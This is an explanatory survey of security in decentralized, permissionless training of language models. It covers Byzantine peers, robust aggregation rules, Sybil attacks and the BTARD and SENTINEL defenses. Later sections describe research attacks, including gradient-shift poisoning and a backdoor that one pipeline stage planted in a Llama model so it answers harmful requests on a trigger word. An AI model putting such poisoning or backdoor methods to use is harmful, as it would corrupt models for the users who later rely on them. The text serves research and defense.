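# Byzantine Tolerance and the Limits of Permissionless AI Training

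## Training a model with strangers' computers

In decentralized training, many parties train one AI model together on their own computers, which communicate over the internet. Large language models are normally trained in data centers, where one company controls thousands of identical chips joined by very fast cables. Since about 2020, research groups and startups have also trained models on pooled machines, from single consumer graphics processors (GPUs) to servers with eight high-end ones. Each participant in a training run, whatever its size, is called a peer. The organization that starts the run and sets its rules is called the operator.

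Some operators accept only peers they have approved in advance, and these runs are called whitelisted. Others call their runs permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the published technical requirements can join without anyone approving who they are. This introduces the problem that a peer may send false or harmful work, either on purpose or because its hardware is faulty. Data centers mostly avoid this problem, and no known method fully protects the model from it.

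### One training step, split among many peers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with parameters that predict badly and corrects them a little at a time. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). It then works back through the model (the backward pass) to calculate the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. An optimizer, the rule for applying corrections, then shifts every parameter in the direction that should lower the loss. A full run repeats this step many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000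 updates.

The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Every peer holds the whole model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch. The peers then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. In an older arrangement, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, took as their model, a central server does the combining:

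x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here x(t) is the list of parameters at step t, V₁ to Vₙ are the gradients that the n peers sent, γ sets the size of the step, and F is the rule that combines the gradients into one. In ordinary training, F is the average. Much of the security research is about what to use instead.

Data parallelism requires each peer to have enough memory for the entire model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by dividing the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and giving each stage to a different peer. The peer with the first stage runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to a peer with the second stage, and so on through the last stage. Gradients then travel back along the same chain. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the startup Pluralis Research combined the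 two methods, splitting an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and having several peers hold copies of each one. Owners of consumer GPUs could therefore help train a model too large for any of their own machines.

The choice between data and pipeline parallelism affects security as well as memory. A data-parallel peer proposes a change to the whole model, which others can compare with the other peers' proposals. A pipeline peer also passes on activations for a particular piece of text. In Agora, only one peer per stage processes that piece, so there is normally no second set of activations to compare with the first.

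### Why peers send rare, compressed updates

Both methods were developed for data-center cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits at best, and often less. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single gradient exchange over a residential connection takes tens of minutes for a model with billions of parameters, while a data center completes an entire step in under a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about eight days per update and some 5,000 years in total.

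Pipelines do little better without compression. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculated that for a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the activations for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) come to 67 megabytes, which take five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. One forward pass through the whole chain would take around three minutes, compared with 180 milliseconds over data-center links.

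Peers can also leave during training. Standard training software fixes its list of machines at the start, and if one disappears in the middle of an exchange, the others wait for it until the job aborts. Data centers handle this by saving copies of the model and restarting. Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Restarting doesn't work when a peer disconnects every few minutes.

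The usual remedy for slow links is to talk less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted an existing idea from federated learning, a way of training on data that stays on its owners' devices, to language models. Every peer starts a round from the same shared parameters θ and trains alone, on its own data, for H steps. Peer r ends up with its own version, θᵣ, and sends only the difference:

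Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

This difference is called a pseudo-gradient. The peers average their pseudo-gradients and use the result like a gradient to update the shared model for the next round. The Google DeepMind team tested this with eight peers, 500 local steps per round and a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for a conventional run with the same amount of data and computing, while the peers communicated 500 times less. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Increasing the number of local steps per round from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

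Peers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Each peer trained for 30 steps, then split its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values. It kept only the 64 largest values in each block and rounded each to 2 bits, with 12 more bits to record its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. The peer stored what it left out and carried most of it over into the next round's update. Peers spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds communicating. Pluralis uses a different method to compress activations about a hundredfold, which cuts Snewin's five seconds to 0.05.

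These techniques made training over the internet practical but made each message harder to check. In the Covenant-72B run, one pseudo-gradient took 20 minutes of work on at least eight top-end GPUs. Checking it by repeating the work would take about as much computation.

### Byzantine participants and the harm they can do

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and may collude with others. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning and assumed that attackers know the combining rule and everything the honest peers have sent. A defense that works against such attackers also works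 against accidental faults, such as a bad memory chip in a volunteer's computer.

Peers that crash are much easier to handle than Byzantine ones. *Go With The Flow* (2025) presents a pipeline method that survives peers dropping out, but acknowledges that a Byzantine peer could keep the model from learning by sending random activations. Snewin notes that random gradients take less work to produce than correct ones, so even peers with no wish to sabotage training have a reason to fake their contributions wherever an operator pays for them.

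An attacker can try to stop the run by refusing to send data before the deadline, which *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) lists among its attack types. An attacker can also wreck the shared parameters by sending an absurdly large update. These attacks are expensive for the operator but visible, and an operator with a saved copy of the model can restore it.

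Dishonest participants can degrade the model without stopping the run, so that training finishes with a somewhat worse result. Operators may find this hard to notice because they do not know what loss the run would have reached if every participant had been honest, and poor data or a badly chosen setting could equally explain a disappointing loss curve.

The remaining harm is a backdoor, a hidden behavior planted in the model. The model acts normally until a particular phrase or topic appears, then does what the attacker wants. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) lists altering a model's behavior through incorrect gradients alongside plain sabotage. The loss may look normal throughout such an attack. In the Covenant-72B run, the main test of an update was whether it lowered the loss on a small sample of text. This is a sensible guard against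 degradation, but an update that lowers the loss and also installs a backdoor could in principle pass. The attack would harm the model's later users, who had no part in the run.

### Why a plain average is unsafe

Suppose ten peers each propose a change to a single parameter. Nine send 1 and the tenth sends −1000. The mean is (9 − 1000) / 10 = −99.1, so one peer has reversed the direction of the update and made it about a hundred times too large. The median, the middle of the sorted values, is still 1.

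Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine peer who knows what the others sent can also set the average to any value it likes. To get a mean of U from n peers, it sends nU minus the sum of the other peers' values. In the example, sending 41 produces a mean of 5, and sending −9 produces a mean of 0, which freezes the parameter. Giving the peers different fixed weights does not help, since the attacker can adjust for them.

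Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits what a minority can do. The median is the simplest such rule. As long as fewer than half the values come from attackers, it must lie within the range of the honest ones. In an open run, an attacker can break that condition by posing as many peers (a Sybil attack). Honest peers also train on different text, so their values vary, and an attacker who stays within that variation can push the result in the same direction round after round. A model also has billions of parameters rather than one, and Blanchard and colleagues found that extending the median's guarantee to long lists of numbers takes considerably more work.

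The Covenant-72B run used a milder precaution, scaling each pseudo-gradient relative to the median size so that no peer could dominate by submitting a very large one. Shrinking the attacker's −1000 to −1 would give a mean of 0.8, so the attacker would still pull the mean in the wrong direction, but with no more weight than any other peer.

### What "permissionless" leaves open

An operator can open one part of a run and keep tight control of another, so the word says little until it is attached to a role. Four questions bring out the differences:

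1. Who may join? The answer can be anyone, anyone with certain hardware, or a list of approved names.
2. Which tasks may they do? Training the model directly gives a peer more influence than, say, generating text that someone else will check before using it.
3. Who checks the work? It may be the operator, the other peers, a validator (a party that scores contributions and decides which ones count) or nobody.
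4. Who can exclude a peer, or stop the run altogether?

Both of the recent runs described so far carry the label, but they differ on these questions. Anyone could submit pseudo-gradients to Covenant-72B, but the operator expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and a validator selected at most 20 contributors per round. The Pluralis run accepted consumer GPUs, but a single gatekeeper, the Authorizer, had to check each one's software package and assign it to a stage. Both runs therefore still relied on a central party. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) noted in mid-2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized yet, although some developers were aiming for that.

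### Two claims about where this leads

The first claim is that security needs push these runs toward vetted consortia, groups of known organizations that pool their computers and trust one another by agreement or contract. Early work gives this some support. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) trained a Bengali language model with 40 volunteers for *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*. They admitted people through an allowlist, partly to credit contributions and partly to keep out malicious peers. Gorbunov and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, called trust in each participant "a major roadblock" to volunteer training and argued that in many practical cases the overhead of Byzantine protection outweighs the benefit of collaborating.

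Covenant-72B is some evidence against this claim, since it accepted submissions from unapproved peers and produced a larger model than the whitelisted runs that Lidin and colleagues compare it with. Epoch AI expects that trust and coordination problems will not ultimately prevent training at scale. In the note attached to that judgment, however, it discusses mismatched and unreliable hardware and makes no argument about malicious peers.

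The second claim is that distributed computing makes it impossible to govern training on the scale of the most capable models. Several laws single out models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that enforcement relies on large clusters being hard to hide, and that low-communication methods might let a developer spread the same work over many sites, each too small to require reporting. He thinks countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing can make this much harder.

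Rahman's evader is a single well-funded developer that controls all the machines, so the Byzantine problem hardly affects it. Kryś and colleagues call this case distributed training and reserve "decentralised" for training on community-supplied computers with no central coordinator. Weak defenses against bad peers could hold back the community version without affecting the corporate one.

Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that the community version would reduce risk overall, but he says its most serious long-term danger is the "No-Off Problem", meaning that no single party could halt a model that a whole network trains and runs. He also describes a crude way to stop a run in an emergency, in which alarmed outsiders would join it repeatedly and submit bad gradients until it failed. This would work only while the network checked peers' work imperfectly, so improving its resistance to Byzantine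 participants would also make it harder for outsiders to stop.

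## How many attackers training can survive: the proofs and the BTARD experiment

Replacing the average with a robust rule puts proven bounds on the harm that a minority of attackers can do. These bounds hold only while the attacker fraction (the share of peers that attackers control) stays below a threshold, which is hard to ensure in an open run.

### Krum and the one-half limit

One way to choose among updates, which are long lists of numbers, is to take the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. The first sends an update so extreme that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The second sends that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule always picks the second attacker's update.

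Their own rule, Krum, leaves the most distant updates out of the comparison. With n peers and at most f attackers, each update Vᵢ gets a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. An attacker can still win, but only by sitting close to some honest peers, since there are too few attackers to fill the list of neighbors. The proof requires

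2f + 2 < n

so a group of 20 peers can include up to eight attackers. Under the proof's conditions, Krum's choice points on average less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, the one that all the data together would give.

The proof also requires honest peers to agree fairly closely. The typical error in an honest peer's gradient must be smaller than the length of the true gradient divided by a factor that grows with f. For 20 peers, this factor is about 12 with five attackers and 28 with eight. Bigger batches reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as much data. The condition becomes harder to meet late in training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum.

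No rule that sees only the peers' updates can cope once attackers reach half. Suppose ten peers send values near 0 and ten send values near 1,000. Either group could be the honest one, and the rule would receive the same 20 numbers in both cases. Whatever it returns will be wrong by about 500 or more in one of them, and attackers can replace 1,000 with any number they like. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the general result that the error can be unbounded when the attacker fraction δ exceeds one half. Even below that point, there are cases in which every rule has an average squared error of at least

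δρ²

where ρ² limits the average squared distance between two honest updates. More disagreement among honest peers gives attackers more room.

Guarantees weaken well before attackers make up half of the peers. For a slightly adapted Krum with f attackers among n peers, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. With 100 peers, that multiplier is 6.75 for 10 attackers, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. The guarantee for Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, weakens in a similar way, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022).

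The one-half limit applies to rules that judge peers only by comparing them with one another. A validator that tests each update on its own sample of text, as in Covenant-72B, has more evidence and could in principle identify an honest minority. The run then depends on the validator's honesty and on how hard its test is to cheat.

### Small pushes in the same direction

Krum and the median are designed to reject outliers. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack that doesn't send any. Honest peers' values for each parameter are spread around a mean. The attackers estimate this mean and the standard deviation from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's data, and then all send

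mean + z × standard deviation

The attackers choose z so that a few honest peers will probably lie even further out than the attackers' value. With 24 attackers among 50 peers, two such honest peers are enough to put the median on that value, which allows a z of 1.75.

Krum fails for a related reason. In a model with a million parameters, every honest update is far from the mean on some parameters, and these deviations add up to a large distance. The attackers' update is slightly off on every parameter and can end up closer to the other updates. If several attackers send identical updates, the distance between those updates is zero, which lowers their scores further.

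Baruch and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with about a million parameters, trained by 51 peers. In one experiment, about 20% of the peers tried to ruin the model by shifting every parameter by one standard deviation. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

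| Combining rule | Share of accuracy lost to sabotage | Accuracy on normal images with backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan (repeated Krum, then trimming) | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The undefended run did best in every column. Averaging diluted the attackers' shift among all the peers, while the robust rules gave it more weight. Averaging is still unsafe, because one enormous update can ruin the average. With stronger settings on an easier task, the backdoor also worked every time against plain averaging.

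The shift does damage because it recurs every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules without memory cannot prevent this. If a rule uses only the current round's updates and ignores who sent them, attackers can hold the model away from the optimum by an amount proportional to δσ², where σ² is the variance of honest gradients, no matter how long training runs. The result applies to Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean.

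Their remedy is for each peer to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) gᵢ(t) + β mᵢ(t−1)

Here gᵢ(t) is peer i's new gradient. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Honest peers' errors are random and partly cancel, so their averages move closer together. If an attacker pushes in the same direction at every step, the push does not cancel, and the attacker's average begins to stand out.

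The server then combines the momentums by centered clipping. It subtracts the previous round's result from each peer's momentum, shortens any difference longer than a set radius τ to that length, and adds the average difference to the previous result. A single peer can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. In tests on an image classifier with 25 peers, 5 or 11 of them attackers, the results under the strongest known attacks were very close to those of unattacked training.

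The theory is weaker than those tests might suggest. The proof for centered clipping covers attacker fractions only up to 10%. In the general result for momentum with a robust rule, the remaining error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to

√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

Adding peers reduces 1/n but doesn't change δ. If a tenth of the peers are hostile, δ is the larger term once there are more than ten peers, so a big network benefits much less from its size than it would without attackers.

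### The error floor when honest peers hold different data

Robust rules can also throw away useful information when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits, because gradients from the other digits looked like outliers. They warn that the same problem may arise in language tasks, which often involve rare but large gradients.

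It gets worse when each peer has its own kind of data. If only one peer has text in a rare language, its gradient will look strange, and the server cannot know whether it comes from an attacker or from the sole source of that language. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), the same three researchers turned this ambiguity into a lower bound. For any training method, there are cases in which the final model x satisfies

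E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient of the honest peers' combined loss, which is zero at the optimum. ζ² limits how far individual honest peers' gradients lie from their average, and Ω means "at least a constant times". More training steps or more computing power would not reduce this lower bound. It is zero only if there are no attackers or if all honest peers have the same data distribution.

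They also devised an attack in which the attackers copy one honest peer, so every message is valid but that peer's data counts several times. With 5 attackers among 25 peers, a model trained with Krum reached 90% accuracy when the peers' data was well mixed and 37% when each peer held different digits. Averaging random pairs of updates before applying Krum raised the 37% to 53%. The averaging makes the inputs more alike, but it also lets each attacker contaminate an honest partner's update, so the fraction of contaminated inputs may be double the fraction of attackers.

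The floor also vanishes if the model is large enough to fit every peer's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients then reach zero at the same parameters. Language models are unlikely to reach this point in pretraining, as they see most of their text only once or a few times and never predict it perfectly. A simpler solution is to have every peer draw random batches from one public dataset, but the operator then has to give up on attracting contributors with private or specialized data.

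### When one attacker can be many peers

All these bounds assume a limit on δ. In a run with 20 honest peers and free registration, one person with 21 accounts has a majority.

Another weakness of the memory-based method is that a peer's history is useful only if the peer stays the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group could turn Byzantine every round, their impossibility result would apply to every method, including those with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, "perhaps using some identification", which a permissionless run is meant to avoid.

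Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, explained in 2002 why this is so hard to avoid. A computer on a network knows the others only through their messages. Two accounts can prove they belong to different parties only by doing something that a single party could not, such as storing a large amount of data or solving two hard puzzles in a limited time. This leaves several openings:

- A party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as 1,000 members.
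- If the tests happen at different times, even a weak party can take them one after another and collect any number of accounts.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, attackers with enough accounts to meet the vouching requirement can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, a system can prevent the attack only if its participants have nearly equal resources and are tested simultaneously across the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. An operator has three main substitutes, each with its own trust assumptions.

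Approved identity is the most reliable defense against Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity and cancels those that are lost or stolen. In practice, this requires manual or in-person checks, which are slow and expensive for a large network. Approval also doesn't ensure that a peer's computer is secure or that its owner will behave.

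An operator could instead make extra accounts cost money by requiring a deposit for each one and confiscating it when a peer cheats. This assumes that attackers cannot outspend the honest peers, that they care more about the deposit than about harming the model, and that someone can prove the cheating. A weaker penalty is to withhold payment. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that anyone can join and that pays for each completed piece of training work. Validators rerun part of a randomly chosen peer's work, and peers don't know when a validator is watching. The threat of losing pay should discourage people who want to be paid for nothing, but a saboteur may not care. The design also relies on honest validators and a central coordinator.

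The remaining substitute is proven computation, which gives an account influence only after it has done verified work, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one GPU among ten accounts. This method assumes that the checks are sound and that attackers have less computing power than the honest peers. The second assumption is fragile in a small run, since anyone who rents 16 GPUs can match 16 volunteers. The work must also continue for as long as the account has influence, because otherwise one computer could pass the test for one account and then move on to another.

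### BTARD: random checks and permanent bans

Gorbunov and colleagues combined proven computation with centered clipping in a protocol called BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce). It has no trusted server and no permanent validators. All peers can access the whole dataset, and each training step works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch, so anyone can reproduce its gradient. The peer divides its gradient into n parts and publishes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing the numbers later.
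2. Each peer collects one part from everybody, combines the copies by centered clipping and sends back the result.
3. The peers draw a random number together. Each commits to a secret value before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can steer the outcome.
4. The random number defines a test of the combined parts. Every peer publishes a few numbers that must add up to zero if the peers who did the combining were honest.
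5. The same draw selects one or more validators and the peers they will check. A validator recomputes its target's gradient in place of its own work for the next step.

If the validator reports a mismatch, every peer recomputes the disputed gradient. They ban the accused if it cheated and the accuser if it lied. When a peer fails to send data to only one other peer, the victim cannot prove this to the rest, so BTARD lets any peer remove another if it leaves too. Honest peers use this only against attackers, so each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, and attackers who start as a minority cannot become a majority this way.

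Clipping limits the damage attackers can do before random checks catch them. Through false gradients, b attackers can cause a shift of only about τb/n per step, but without the checks they could repeat it indefinitely. If all 7 attackers among 16 peers cheat, a single randomly chosen validator has roughly a one in four chance at each step of being honest and catching one of them. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that training converges for any fixed attacker fraction below one half. If the target accuracy is high enough, the number of steps is of the same order as in a run without attackers.

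That proof covers a list of peers that can only shrink. For newcomers, BTARD adds a probation period. A new peer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the others leave its gradients out of the model until randomly chosen validators have approved T of them. One missing or incorrect hash leads to a ban, even after probation. The number of newcomers on probation can be at most half the number of trusted peers.

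Suppose an attacker has one GPU and two accounts, and does the work for the first account with probability p and for the second otherwise. The expected number of accounts that pass is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

If the attacker divides the work equally and T is 10, this comes to about 0.002. Supporting one account honestly gives 1. An attacker therefore does best with as many accounts as its GPUs can support.

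Gorbunov and colleagues call this a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it. A banned attacker can return under a new name after another probation, so bans in an open run aren't permanent. Attackers can also approve one another without doing the validation work and use the time saved to support extra accounts. The defense therefore requires that attackers start with somewhat less than half of the computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making probation long enough for the model to recover between attacks. In their tests, a probation lasting 10% of the training run was more than three times as long as the longest recovery.

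### BTARD under attack

The first tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier, with seven attackers among 16 peers. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then all attacked at every step. In some attacks, they sent reversed gradients or vectors in a shared random direction, both at 1,000 times normal size. Other attacks used wrong labels, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, a reversed copy of the honest peers' average gradient, or the small shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*.

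The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough against every attack except the small shifts, which required two for reliable recovery. The other defenses in the comparison, including the median and centered clipping with a trusted server, failed against most attacks. With only three attackers, one validator was always enough.

The language experiments used ALBERT-large, a text model that learns to fill in missing words. They were considerably narrower:

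| Model | Peers | Attackers | Validators per step | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 7 | 1 or 2 | All six |
| ALBERT-large | 16 | 7 | 1 | Reversed gradients, random direction, wrong labels |
| ALBERT-large | 64 | 31 | 4 | Reversed gradients, random direction |

Some attacks raised ALBERT's loss sharply, but training recovered much faster than it would have by starting over. In the 64-peer test, the honest peers banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues ran each of the two attacks only once at that size.

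The BTARD experiment on ALBERT left out the small-shift attack because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step. That is a practical obstacle for attackers who want to know the honest average exactly, but Baruch and colleagues' version estimates the average from the attackers' own machines, so the obstacle doesn't rule the attack out. BTARD therefore has no language-model result for the attack that was hardest to handle on images.

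The protection added little overhead. Validators used between a sixteenth and an eighth of the computing power. Clipping added less than 3% to the time per step, or less than 4% during an attack. In runs without attackers, ResNet-18's final accuracy changed by at most 0.6% and ALBERT's loss rose by at most 1.3%. However, the 16 ALBERT peers were identical cloud machines, each with one small GPU and a network link of about a gigabyte per second, many times faster than a home connection.

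### From ALBERT to current runs

BTARD's tests differ from current runs more in model size and how often peers exchange updates than in the number of peers. Its larger test had 64 peers, while Covenant-72B combined at most 20 contributions per round. But that test trained ALBERT-large, which has about 18 million parameters, and the Covenant model is some 4,000 times larger. Each Covenant peer also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, whereas BTARD's peers exchanged gradients at every step.

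A BTARD accusation makes every peer recompute one gradient, but the same procedure in the Covenant run would have made every peer repeat a full 20-minute round of training. Hashes also match only if the results are identical to the last digit, and different types of GPU can round the same calculation differently. IOTA's validators accept results that are very similar but not identical, which leaves a margin that an attacker could use.

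The proofs don't carry over automatically either. They assume that an honest peer sends an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the current shared model. A pseudo-gradient is the sum of many steps, most of which start from parameters that only the peer sending it has. Summing steps might help a defense as momentum does, by canceling some of the random error. But the peers' copies of the model also drift apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that they diverge further as the number of local steps grows. Larger differences between honest peers' updates increase ρ², which makes attackers' updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

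In 2021, Data and Diggavi published a Byzantine-resilient method for training with local steps. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that its running time grows at least with the square of the number of parameters. For 72 billion parameters, that would be on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations each time the peers combined their work.

Compression would also weaken the median and Krum. Covenant peers left all but 64 of every 4,096 values at zero. The median at any position would be zero unless more than half of the peers chose that position, so a plain median would erase most of the update. If peers rarely chose the same positions, an all-zero update would be closer to each honest update than the honest updates were to one another, so an attacker could stall training under Krum by sending only zeros.

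*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents an aggregation rule that strongly limits attackers' influence and has a running time that grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. In experiments, the rule neutralized many known attacks and sacrificed little accuracy when there were no attacks. This makes strong robust aggregation practical for much larger models, but it cannot remove the one-half limit or stop one party from opening many accounts. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits Multi-Krum and the search for an optimal definition of robustness, while *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have used for large language models.

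Pipeline training needs a different kind of protection, because a peer can corrupt the activations it passes on before there are any gradients to combine. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks the integrity of the work stage by stage.

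## Attacks tested on decentralized language-model training

In 2021, Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD on ALBERT, an 18-million-parameter model that few people would call large. Lu, Yuan and colleagues then attacked models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023). *Go With The Flow* therefore overstated the gap in September 2025 when it called work on training large language models with Byzantine nodes "non-existent".

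Very little work did exist when the remark was made, and two of the people behind it helped to add more. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked decentralized reinforcement learning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor from inside a pipeline. In all of these experiments, the researchers ran both the attack and the training it targeted, and the largest model they attacked was about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

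### Sabotage from inside a pipeline

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with the layers split into stages. In a set share of training steps, one randomly chosen stage either reversed the sign of its activations or sent random noise in place of gradients. The first and last stages were always honest.

When the attacker struck in 70% of steps, training usually collapsed. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 22.6 on scientific abstracts without an attack and about 1,384 under either attack. When the attacker struck in 30% of steps, the attacked model did better than the clean one in seven of 12 comparisons. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting (memorizing the training text), because they had switched off a standard precaution against it. With such a weak baseline, the experiment provides little evidence of how much damage occasional attacks do.

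Their defense gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers, so it can redo that stage's work and raise an alarm if the results differ. When attacks reversed the activations in half of all steps, the defense cut the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Bloom model from 818 to 28. However, the peers do every calculation twice. *SENTINEL*, by researchers at Pluralis, estimates that full duplication halves training speed.

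*SENTINEL* avoids this overhead by checking whether a peer's output looks normal rather than whether it is correct. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and keep running averages of the activations and gradients that pass through. A peer gets a strike when its output strays too far from the average, and is banned after five. The verifiers need no GPUs. At the cloud prices in the paper, one costs $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a training machine.

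The main test used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 128 peers, with eight copies of each of 16 stages. A quarter of the peers in each stage were hostile. Some of the results were:

| Attack | Final loss, no defense | Final loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | n/a |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations replaced with noise in the normal range | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
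| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced with noise in the normal range | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The method stopped every attack that would have ruined the model, but it missed all the sign-flipping attacks on gradients. According to the paper, attacks too subtle to detect do little harm. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 would not make a training run fail, but it means perplexity is about 19% higher, a degradation that operators find hard to notice.

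Results on larger models were less consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 peers, the verifiers caught 69% of attackers, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. In one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 60% of the peers the verifiers flagged were honest. False alarms also rose sharply when more than about 60% of the attackers coordinated. The verifiers did catch every attacker in a test where the attackers knew the method and imitated its running averages.

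The protection assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, that only honest peers take part in the first 1,000 steps, and that every stage has an honest majority. This last condition is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall. In the main test, four attackers in the same stage, only 3% of the 128 peers, would have violated it.

Assigning peers to stages at random makes such a concentration less likely. For p stages with d copies each, *SENTINEL* proves that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers b satisfies

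b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

With 16 stages and a 1% risk of failure, this guarantee covers no attackers unless each stage has at least 16 copies. With 100 copies per stage, it covers an attacker fraction of up to 31%. The formula is conservative, so smaller runs may often be safe in practice, but random assignment offers proven protection only when a pipeline has many more peers than stages.

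### A backdoor planted by one stage

*SENTINEL* addresses only disruption and leaves backdoors as an open problem. Ersoy and colleagues showed how serious that problem is. They split the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage, so it saw neither the input text nor the model's answers. It had prepared a backdoored version of its layers, which it gradually blended in during training.

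The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests when they contained the trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model from an unattacked run. The attack barely changed the loss on held-out text, and the model still learned its finance task. Further safety training weakened the backdoor, but it still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests.

The attacker had two advantages that it wouldn't have in every run. First, it knew the starting model, which is normal when a group fine-tunes a public one. A run that starts from random parameters would give the attacker no trained model to prepare its attack on. Second, the experiment used a single pipeline, so no honest peers held copies of the attacker's stage. When several peers hold each stage and combine their updates, as in the Pluralis run, the altered layers should be easier to dilute or notice. Ersoy and colleagues didn't test this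 or any other defense that operates during training.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

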